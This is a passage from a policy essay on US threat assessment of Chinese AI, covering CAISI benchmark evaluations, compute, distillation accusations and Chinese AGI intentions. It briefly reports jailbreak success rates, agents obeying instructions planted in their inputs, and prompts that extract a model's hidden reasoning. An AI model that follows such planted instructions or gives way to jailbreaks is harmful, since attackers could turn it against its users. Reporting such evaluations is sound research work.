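4. The first state knows that it meant no harm and assumes that this was obvious, so it takes the rival's build-up as a sign of aggression.
5. It builds more, and both end up poorer and less safe than when they started.

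Being honest about its intentions may not make a state seem less threatening. Current Affairs' *What Everyone Should Know About the ‘Security Dilemma’* (2024) cites the scholar Stephen Walt's point that Russia could have valid reasons to feel threatened by NATO's expansion even if NATO had no aggressive plans. The illusion of transparency, the tendency to overestimate how clearly others see one's intentions, makes this problem worse. Kahneman and Renshon quote Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state during the Korean War, who insisted that China could not have had a "shred of evidence" of hostile intent as American-led forces drove towards its border. China had warned that it would intervene, and it sent almost 800,000 troops.

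Jervis argued that the security dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when preparations for the two look alike. AI probably meets the second condition, since a model that finds flaws in software can help repair a network or break into one. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including one that models an AI race by combining the security dilemma with the economics of patent races. However, the dilemma exists only if both sides mainly want security. If one wants to dominate, the other is right to be afraid, and restraint could be the more dangerous choice.

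Jervis's five steps do not include accidents. Each government watches the other's strength, so it sees an accident in its rival's laboratory mainly as a setback for the rival.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

The classic examples of threat inflation come from the early Cold War, when American officials twice feared that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range weapons. At an air show in July 1955, the Soviet air force displayed its new Bison bomber. According to the usual account, ten aircraft flew past, circled out of sight and came back with eight more, so observers counted 28. US Air Force intelligence pressed for high forecasts, and in August 1956 the American intelligence agencies jointly predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960. It actually had fewer than 200.

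The missile gap followed the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. In August 1958 US intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Two years later, the Air Force expected 200 by the middle of 1961, the CIA 150, and the Army and Navy 50. By September 1961, with photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Later evidence suggests that as few as four missiles were in service.

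The Air Force gained most. In 1956 Congress gave it roughly $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested, largely for B-52 bombers, and in the 1960s the Air Force built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. John F. Kennedy used the missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. Khrushchev also benefited, but only while Americans believed his boasts about Soviet missiles.

Psychology explains only part of this. All the services, including the Army and Navy, guessed too high, as one would expect if they all inferred what the Soviet Union would build from what it could build. But shared habits cannot explain why the Air Force's figure was four times the Army's and Navy's. The Air Force wanted money for bombers and missiles, while the other two competed with it for the same budget. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* goes further, arguing that American power lets leaders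 pursue ambitious aims abroad and that they exaggerate dangers mostly to win public support for those aims.

Experience does little to correct the exaggeration. NDU Press (2016), the National Defense University's publisher, pointed out that avoiding a needless confrontation brings a country only a "quiet success" that makes no headlines.

### Threats the agencies underestimated

American intelligence has also badly underestimated the Soviet Union. The Soviets tested their first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. A CIA memorandum dated 20 September still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most likely. After the missile gap, forecasters seem to have overcorrected. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared the Pentagon's predictions from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union had built, and found them mostly too low.

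India's nuclear tests of May 1998 surprised American intelligence agencies after decades of studying the country. The CIA had considered the possibility of an Indian bomb as early as 1958, according to documents obtained by the National Security Archive. India's new governing party had publicly promised to make the country a nuclear power, but analysts assumed that fear of American sanctions would stop it. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee called the lack of warning "a colossal failure", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*. Analysts have reason to fear being blamed for missing a threat more than being accused of exaggerating one, because the accusation of exaggeration usually comes years later, if at all.

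The Soviet biological weapons programme may be the biggest failure of threat assessment. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its work on them until the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions but did not grasp the scale until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a leak, and for the next decade the main dispute was over whether Moscow had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. The question was legitimate, and the Americans turned out to be right. But the leak was also a deadly laboratory accident, and American officials treated it mainly as evidence of what a rival was hiding.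 Analysts with the same habits might treat an accident at a Chinese AI laboratory as a clue to how advanced the laboratory was.

These failures make it risky to assume that official warnings about a rival are inflated. Analysts have underestimated threats because of secret programmes and sudden decisions, and have exaggerated them because of public boasting and competition for budgets. Both errors are possible with Chinese AI, since companies advertise their models and the army does not publish its plans.

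### Threats without an enemy

Intelligence analysts can recognise threats that involve no hostile actor, such as disease. In January 2000 the US intelligence agencies published a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal kind of joint assessment, on the global threat from infectious diseases. They set out three scenarios for the next twenty years and judged which was most likely. The annual threat assessments under President Biden also covered pandemics and climate change.

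Analysts can therefore set Singer's formula aside when they have other evidence and expertise to draw on. For infectious diseases, they had death counts, a long history of epidemics, and specialists at the Pentagon's medical intelligence centre. They had nothing comparable for loss of control over AI.

These habits help explain why the agencies describe China as having a goal and a target date, and why they might overlook the safety implications of a Chinese accident. They do not explain why AI accidents get less space than epidemics, which also have no hostile actor behind them. They also cannot explain changes over a year or two, because the way analysts think is unlikely to have changed that fast. For example, the AI passages mentioned AI-assisted chemical weapons in the 2024 assessment but not in the 2025 one.

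## How the United States measures Chinese AI capabilities

The first term in Singer's formula for threat is capability, which Cold War analysts had to estimate from air shows and satellite photographs. Chinese AI is easier to examine because many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so American officials can download them and test them on their own machines. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has done so repeatedly since 2025. It usually reports the results as a capability gap, the number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones.

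### From test scores to months

The clearest example is CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). The centre tested the model on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) in five domains. It committed to the full set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those that gave inconvenient results.

Two of the nine tests were held out, meaning their questions are not public. Public questions may have been in a model's training data, in which case a high score reflects memory more than skill. One held-out test was a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI built the other, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a working program in a different programming language. CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that its copy of the model worked properly. For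 tasks with many steps, it gave every model the same simple agent software and the same limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

The strongest American model in the comparison was OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 44% |
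| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% |

DeepSeek came close on six tests and fell far behind on the two held-out ones and the hacking challenges, so the overall result depends a good deal on how one combines the scores. CAISI gives each domain equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain, so the single abstract reasoning test counts as much as the three maths tests together. DeepSeek is about 14 percentage points behind in a plain average of the nine scores and 20 behind under CAISI's weighting. The weighting is defensible, because three maths tests on which every top model gets a nearly perfect score would otherwise reduce the influence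 of the other tests.

CAISI does not stop at averages, since 70% on a hard test may show more ability than 90% on an easy one. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. In the one-parameter version, model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

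pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that together best fit all the results, in this case from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

The formula is easier to read as odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, which equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI converts abilities into points, like chess ratings, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 roughly 12 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task (3^(460/200) ≈ 12). On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. On one that DeepSeek solves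 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99%, which is why there is hardly any gap on easy exams.

CAISI converts the gap in scores into months by plotting each model's score against its release date. For each country, it fits a straight line through the models that beat every earlier model from that country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, or how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models are at now. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier, and the lines were also roughly eight months apart.

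A lag in months therefore depends on how fast the leader is improving as well as on the size of the gap. American models had gained about 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 a month. If they had improved half as fast, the same gap would have been a lag of sixteen months.

CAISI gives each of the two scores a margin of error of 28 points, or about two weeks of progress at that pace. The margin covers chance variation in the results but not the choice of tests, which matters far more. The one-parameter model also assumes a single underlying ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro is excellent at competition maths and mediocre at hacking, so a score of 800 doesn't describe either ability well.

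### Results from 2025 and 2026

CAISI had tested earlier DeepSeek models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The security gap was larger. When given a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were processing.

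In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model was the most capable from China at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's. It solved 40% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5, but beat GPT-5 on a test of competition maths, by 93.1% to 91.8%.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The estimated lag was therefore six months, down from eight, though the two figures are not strictly comparable. The July assessment lists no results for abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek's weakest areas in May, and this omission may have made the newer model look more capable.

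Later that month, the British and American institutes jointly tested the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. They used ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and asks it to build the most powerful attack it can. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the best American models did so in an average of 20 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the American models reached step 28.5.

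The institutes called these results preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone, while other models' ratings drew on more tests. The institutes did not name the top American models. They switched off some of those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison reflects what American companies can build, which is more than their ordinary customers can use.

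### Why other measures show a smaller gap

Some well-known comparisons make Chinese and American AI look almost equal. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one on a leaderboard. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that when the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out in July, it beat two leading American models in front-end coding tests by Arena, an evaluation company.

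The percentage is the least informative of these figures. Arena ranks models largely by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. If the top rating is around 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and people would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. But these ratings have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage without changing any model's chance of winning. By the same calculation, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 37% behind GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale, but that percentage is arbitrary for the same reason.

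The tests also measure different things. People comparing two answers or two web pages reward clarity and style, and on an easy request two good models may satisfy them equally. Exploiting a flaw in a browser takes hours of work that either succeeds or fails. The gap also varied by test within CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model was about level with American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's. DeepSeek had an obvious reason to report its best results, and its training data may also have included public benchmark questions.

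Estimates of the lag agree much more closely when testers measure similar skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on hacking. It did not sort them by country, but the leading open models it named were Chinese. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI added that its set-up probably underrated the open models slightly. Barry, writing for the research group Epoch AI, reached a similar figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3.

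The newest results concern Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI found that the model performed about as well on three simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June. That is a lag of about four months, and AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same. The true difference in skill may be even smaller, because Moonshot deliberately weakened the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing it (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

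General-purpose indexes give less stable results. At its launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) called it a potentially historic release. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the same index, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). A model that beats one well-known American model may still be far behind the best one, which changes every few weeks. None of these tests covers models that companies have built but not released.

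### Chips and data centres

China is much further behind in computing power, or compute, which is an input to AI. In November 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye) examined a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in China. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite photographs to work out how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. From Huawei's estimated chip sales, they inferred which chips were in use. They estimated that the site had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit), with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

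Comparisons between countries vary even more than comparisons between individual building sites. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, project that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. China looks far stronger when measured by electrical capacity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, counted over 24 gigawatts of data centres in China and 56 in the United States. But this measure includes ordinary data centres, and Huawei chips do less computing per watt. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi also noted that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15.

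All three comparisons leave out the computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade publication citing the South China Morning Post, put the rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, or about twelve times that of the Huawei site.

A country with a small fraction of the compute can trail by half a year or less, because a follower already knows which methods work and because developers can spend compute on serving customers as well as on training. American officials stress another explanation, that Chinese companies have been copying.

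### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models, but American developers forbid rivals to distill theirs. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy.

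The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the methods the advisory described: fake accounts, requests routed through resellers that strip out identifying details, and prompts that coax a model into writing out its hidden reasoning. The agencies also disputed the well-known claim that DeepSeek spent $5.6 million on training, because that figure excluded the cost of the distilled data. They were more careful about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than government direction.

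The Chinese embassy called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China’s development and progress in the AI industry", according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). Lawfare noted that the embassy had dismissed similar White House charges in April as "pure slander". Neither reply addressed the technical details. CyberScoop pointed out that the American position is awkward too, because authors and artists are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission.

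OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all reported attempts by Chinese companies to distil their models, so the practice is fairly well documented. It is much less certain how much of China's progress distillation explains. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told Just Security that it was "part of the reason", a much weaker claim than calling it the core of that progress. In at least one case, the release dates also limit how much a particular model could have contributed. The agencies listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 among the models that Moonshot used to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 in the middle of July, so Moonshot had about six weeks with it at most. Moonshot could have used Fable 5 to refine Kimi K3 in that time, but hardly to build it, though the agencies say Moonshot had drawn on other American models since 2025.

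The test results are consistent with the accusation of distillation but don't prove it. A model trained on another model's answers might do well on familiar kinds of questions and worse on new ones, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did, but so might a model whose developer had concentrated on popular benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor hacking results. That is plausible, since American companies try to stop their public models from writing exploits, which leaves few good examples to copy. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, which only the Chinese companies can do.

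How long the American lead lasts depends partly on how much Chinese models rely on copying. If they depend mainly on it, they will struggle to overtake the models they copy, and better defences would set them back. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves. If copying helps only a little, blocking it will do little, and the American lead depends more on chips. Lawfare leaned toward this second view and called export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China, the most effective tool the government has.

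### Whether the evaluator is neutral

CAISI is part of a government that has declared it intends to win the AI race, and there are reasons to wonder whether this affects its results. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". One test in that evaluation measured how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and American models were very unlikely to do badly on it. Outsiders also cannot check PortBench, which contributed a large part of DeepSeek's deficit in 2026, because CAISI keeps it secret.

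The later evaluations still give good reason to trust the numbers, because CAISI published results that were unfavourable to American companies. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in September 2025 it had found DeepSeek's models more expensive. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, and none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. CAISI also used a prompt recommended by Z.ai in the maths tests, when leaving it out would have lowered GLM-5.2's scores by 5–10%.

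Britain's AISI reached a similar result to CAISI's. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, and AISI found the two models comparable on its own set of short tasks. The institutes work together, so their results are not fully independent, but the British government does not have the same reason to advertise an American lead. It is also unclear which way political pressure would bias the results, because a minister who wants to boast would prefer a wide gap between American and Chinese models, while an official who wants funding or tighter export controls would prefer a narrow one.

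The government's priorities seem to have had more effect on which questions CAISI asks and which answers it puts first. Somebody who wants to know who is winning would naturally lead with the lag in months. AISI calculates nearly the same figure but treats it as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download today's most dangerous hacking abilities without safeguards. The joint report on Kimi K3 includes findings relevant to both readings. The first is that the model performed "significantly below" the best American ones. A later finding is that in one of ten attempts Kimi K3 carried out the entire attack on the simulated company by itself. The simulation had no active defenders, so this shows a danger mainly to small and badly protected networks, but that danger does not depend on how well American models do.

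## How the United States reads China's intentions

Test scores and satellite photographs show roughly what China can do in AI, but they reveal much less about what Chinese leaders want from it, the second term in Singer's formula. The public evidence about their intentions consists mostly of China's own plans and inferences from how it allocates money and chips.

### The official judgement

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) stated without qualification in its 2026 threat assessment that China aims to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. In the 2025 edition, ODNI had written "almost certainly", which in American intelligence writing means a probability of about 95% or more.

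The agencies' judgement concerns AI leadership, which a country could achieve through market share, technical standards or military strength. They did not mention AGI or superintelligence in either edition's passage on AI. In 2026 they described China as driving adoption "at scale", which suggests a plan to spread AI widely more than an effort to build a single dominant system first.

The agencies also see a defensive motive. Gabbard told the House Intelligence Committee in March 2026 that China wanted more technological and other power both to gain influence and "to fend off threats" (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). If so, the security dilemma could apply. In the 2026 chapter on space, the agencies warned that stronger American satellite networks "will pose a security dilemma to U.S. competitors". They did not draw the same conclusion about the American lead in AI,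 although they thought it was spurring rivals.

### The 2017 plan

The 2030 date matches the one in the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released in July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the plan's three steps.

| Year | Aim | Size of core AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan |
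| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan |

The agencies' reading is fair, because China cannot become the primary centre without overtaking the United States. The State Council also called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted China to have a "first-mover advantage". The American agencies used the same phrase about their own country in 2026. The State Council also wanted civilian and military researchers to share their results, and it wanted AI to strengthen national defence.

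The plan is much weaker evidence of a race to AGI. The State Council wrote it five years before ChatGPT and measured success largely by the size of an industry. In *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan (2026) found only one passing reference to AGI in the plan, in a line about mathematical models. The government's AI "megaproject" also spent a modest amount, about $300 million on dozens of small research projects, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China was racing.

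### Spreading AI through the economy

Later policy has concentrated on the use of AI. The AI+ Initiative promotes AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, much as the 2015 "Internet+" programme promoted the internet. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for AI agents and smart devices to be in use across more than 70% of their potential market by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Chan found no direct reference to AGI in the initiative. In a working paper summarised by the HBS AI Institute, Meg Rithmire and Hao Chen call the approach "diffusion-forward".

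The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) continues in this direction. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan described "embodied AI" (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) as one of the plan's major priorities. The planners also called for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, especially on semiconductors. Chan concluded that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI.

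References to "general AI" in Chinese policy are ambiguous because the usual term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Some months later the party newspaper *People's Daily* explained that the term meant AI that can do many tasks, as opposed to specialised AI. Chan and ChinaTalk's Skeptic both take this as evidence that the leaders had nothing dramatic in mind. But the article is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the passage Chan quotes also equates general AI with "strong AI" that generalises as people do, and "strong AI" is a common name for human-level AI.

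The ministries' next actions are better evidence. The industry ministry listed general AI in a funding round alongside the metaverse and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described were to build data centres with 1,024 AI chips each, at a time when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

Chinese investment in AI is also smaller in scale. Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised AI companies a trillion yuan over five years, or about $28 billion a year, but spread it across chips, robotics, new materials and other fields. Export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, so low spending does not prove low ambition. ChinaTalk's Skeptic replies that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but scattered them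 among small and often underused ones.

China's military use of AI is better documented than any state AGI programme. Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies had long wanted AI for attack as well as defence, and The Cipher Brief reports that China is deploying autonomous drones quickly and adding drone swarms to its military doctrine. These reports support treating military AI as a competition, but they are weak evidence that China is pursuing superintelligence, because an army can want better drones without expecting AI to surpass human intelligence.

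### What the laboratories want

Chinese AI executives talk about AGI as freely as American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI". Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, predicted in 2025 that AI would move past AGI to a superintelligence able to improve itself.

Robin Li, who runs Baidu, has said that the best AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to get there. Chinese AI leaders who do want AGI also tend to avoid the short deadlines common in California. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued at a conference in Beijing that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical route once somebody has shown that it works. Anyone who believes this has less reason to try to be first.

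American commentators sometimes quote these executives as though they spoke for the state. Beijing has influence over them, and Liang has met President Xi Jinping. But Xi and his premier meet many executives, and hardware companies had the best seats at the meeting Liang attended. Liang discussed the government's 2025 work programme with the premier. In the resulting document, the government promised wider use of large models but did not make AGI a goal.

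### Chinese policy on safety

In 2017, China's State Council wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable" and aimed to have an initial ability to assess and control its risks by 2025. But the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, including the security of the Communist Party. When Baidu waited months in 2023 for permission to release its chatbot to the public, the regulator was at least as concerned about the political content of the chatbot's answers as about any physical danger.

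Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Beijing's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released in September 2026, explicitly includes loss of control, and that officials plan a law covering AI from development to use. Companies have started to follow. Tencent published an 81-page safety document with outside tests of severe risks, and DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control.

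Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6%, or about 31. American testers have also found Chinese models easier to misuse. Beijing may write sincerely about loss of control over AI and still do little to prevent it, a criticism that also applies to Washington.

American threat assessments say little about China's approach to governing AI, and they don't report that Chinese officials worry about losing control of the technology. The 2025 edition's technology passage on China has one sentence on Chinese AI governance, about Beijing's efforts to win international support for its approach. It is reasonable to report those efforts, since Xi has promoted a new AI organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai and 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy.

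### The case that China is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, made the best-known version of this case in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025). He argues that Americans have described a race for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, without good evidence that China is taking part. That September, he and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, that there was no sign of major investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project, and that it was unclear whether China's leaders even wanted AGI.

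*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying it is plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he disputes the claim that Beijing is already competing for such a lead.

Chan also argues that Beijing would hold back because Chinese officials are unsure that current methods lead to AGI, do not assume that the first country to get there wins everything, and treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. Chan says that nobody "won" the internet and thinks Washington is projecting its own attitudes onto Beijing. Intelligence analysts call this kind of projection mirror-imaging, and in this case it would make the threat look larger.

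*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, by Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, recommends "AI safety in parallel" and calls it modest but vital. Such a policy would make little sense unless Beijing had its own reasons to prevent accidents.

### The case that it is, or soon will be

The evidence about AI+ may also point to an effort to build AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* argues that exposing AI to real-world problems supports China's "march to general AI". *Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025) says Beijing expects true dominance in AI to come from systems that can operate autonomously in the physical world. If AI has to learn from factories and streets to become generally intelligent, then AI+, which fills them with AI, is also an AGI programme, and Americans are wrong to look only for giant language models.

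This argument is serious because nobody knows which route leads to AGI, but it is hard to test because almost any use of AI would count as progress towards the goal. It also describes gradual progress through the economy, which would give the United States more warning than a fast, secret project.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the competition could change completely once the Communist Party mobilises for AGI, even if China is not racing today. He also argues that when AI starts to improve itself, a lead of "mere months" could decide the outcome. American models lead by only about that much. On these assumptions, waiting for proof of Chinese intent would be reckless.

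China has mobilised like this before. After the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 and 2023, Beijing accelerated what Chan himself calls a "Manhattan Project-like" effort to make its own chips. Opinions about AGI can also change quickly. The investor Allen Zhu called believers in AGI "delusional" in 2024, but said a year later that DeepSeek had almost made him a believer. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in *People's Daily* that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI.

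Aschenbrenner's case rests on what China could do, so it would justify racing against any capable rival, whatever its intentions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept much of his picture of superintelligence but recommend the opposite. They judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing" and want Washington to avoid provoking it.

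### What would tell the two readings apart

The obvious worry is that China has a secret AGI programme, given how long the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons work. Chan replies that a government hiding an AGI project would stop its executives from talking about AGI. That is not very convincing, because executives could keep talking whether or not a separate state laboratory existed. China also has models that outsiders cannot test. The better reply is that training a frontier model with current methods takes an enormous number of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide than the fermenters used to make biological weapons.

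Chan proposes watching chip imports, control of computing power and the release of models. ChinaTalk adds money and official language.

| What to watch | Under a state-led race | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The state pools companies' chips in a few huge training clusters | Planners coordinate where data centres go; Chan saw no sign of a takeover in early 2026 |
| Chip imports | Beijing buys every advanced Nvidia chip it can | In early 2026 Beijing was limiting imports to protect Chinese chipmakers |
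| Release of models | The best models become state secrets | Many leading models are still open-weight, but Alibaba keeps its strongest one closed |
| Money | Large state funds go to frontier training | State funds also cover chips, robotics and industry |
| Official language | Leaders set a date for AGI | Leaders set dates for adoption |

The evidence from model releases has become less clear during 2026. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes Chinese laboratory leaders who felt no government pressure to close their models, though press reports suggested that Beijing was considering export limits on the most advanced ones. A closed model is weak evidence of a race anyway, because a company may keep its model closed to make money or prevent misuse.

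Computing power is the most telling of the five signs, but central coordination alone is not enough evidence. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the Five-Year Plan, one contributor explains the order to coordinate data centres as a way to stop local officials from building ones nobody needs. A state takeover of Alibaba's and Tencent's chips for a single training project would be much harder to explain that way. Satellites could spot a new site large enough for such a project, but existing data centres would look the same from above if Beijing commandeered them.

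## The DeepSeek shock of January 2025

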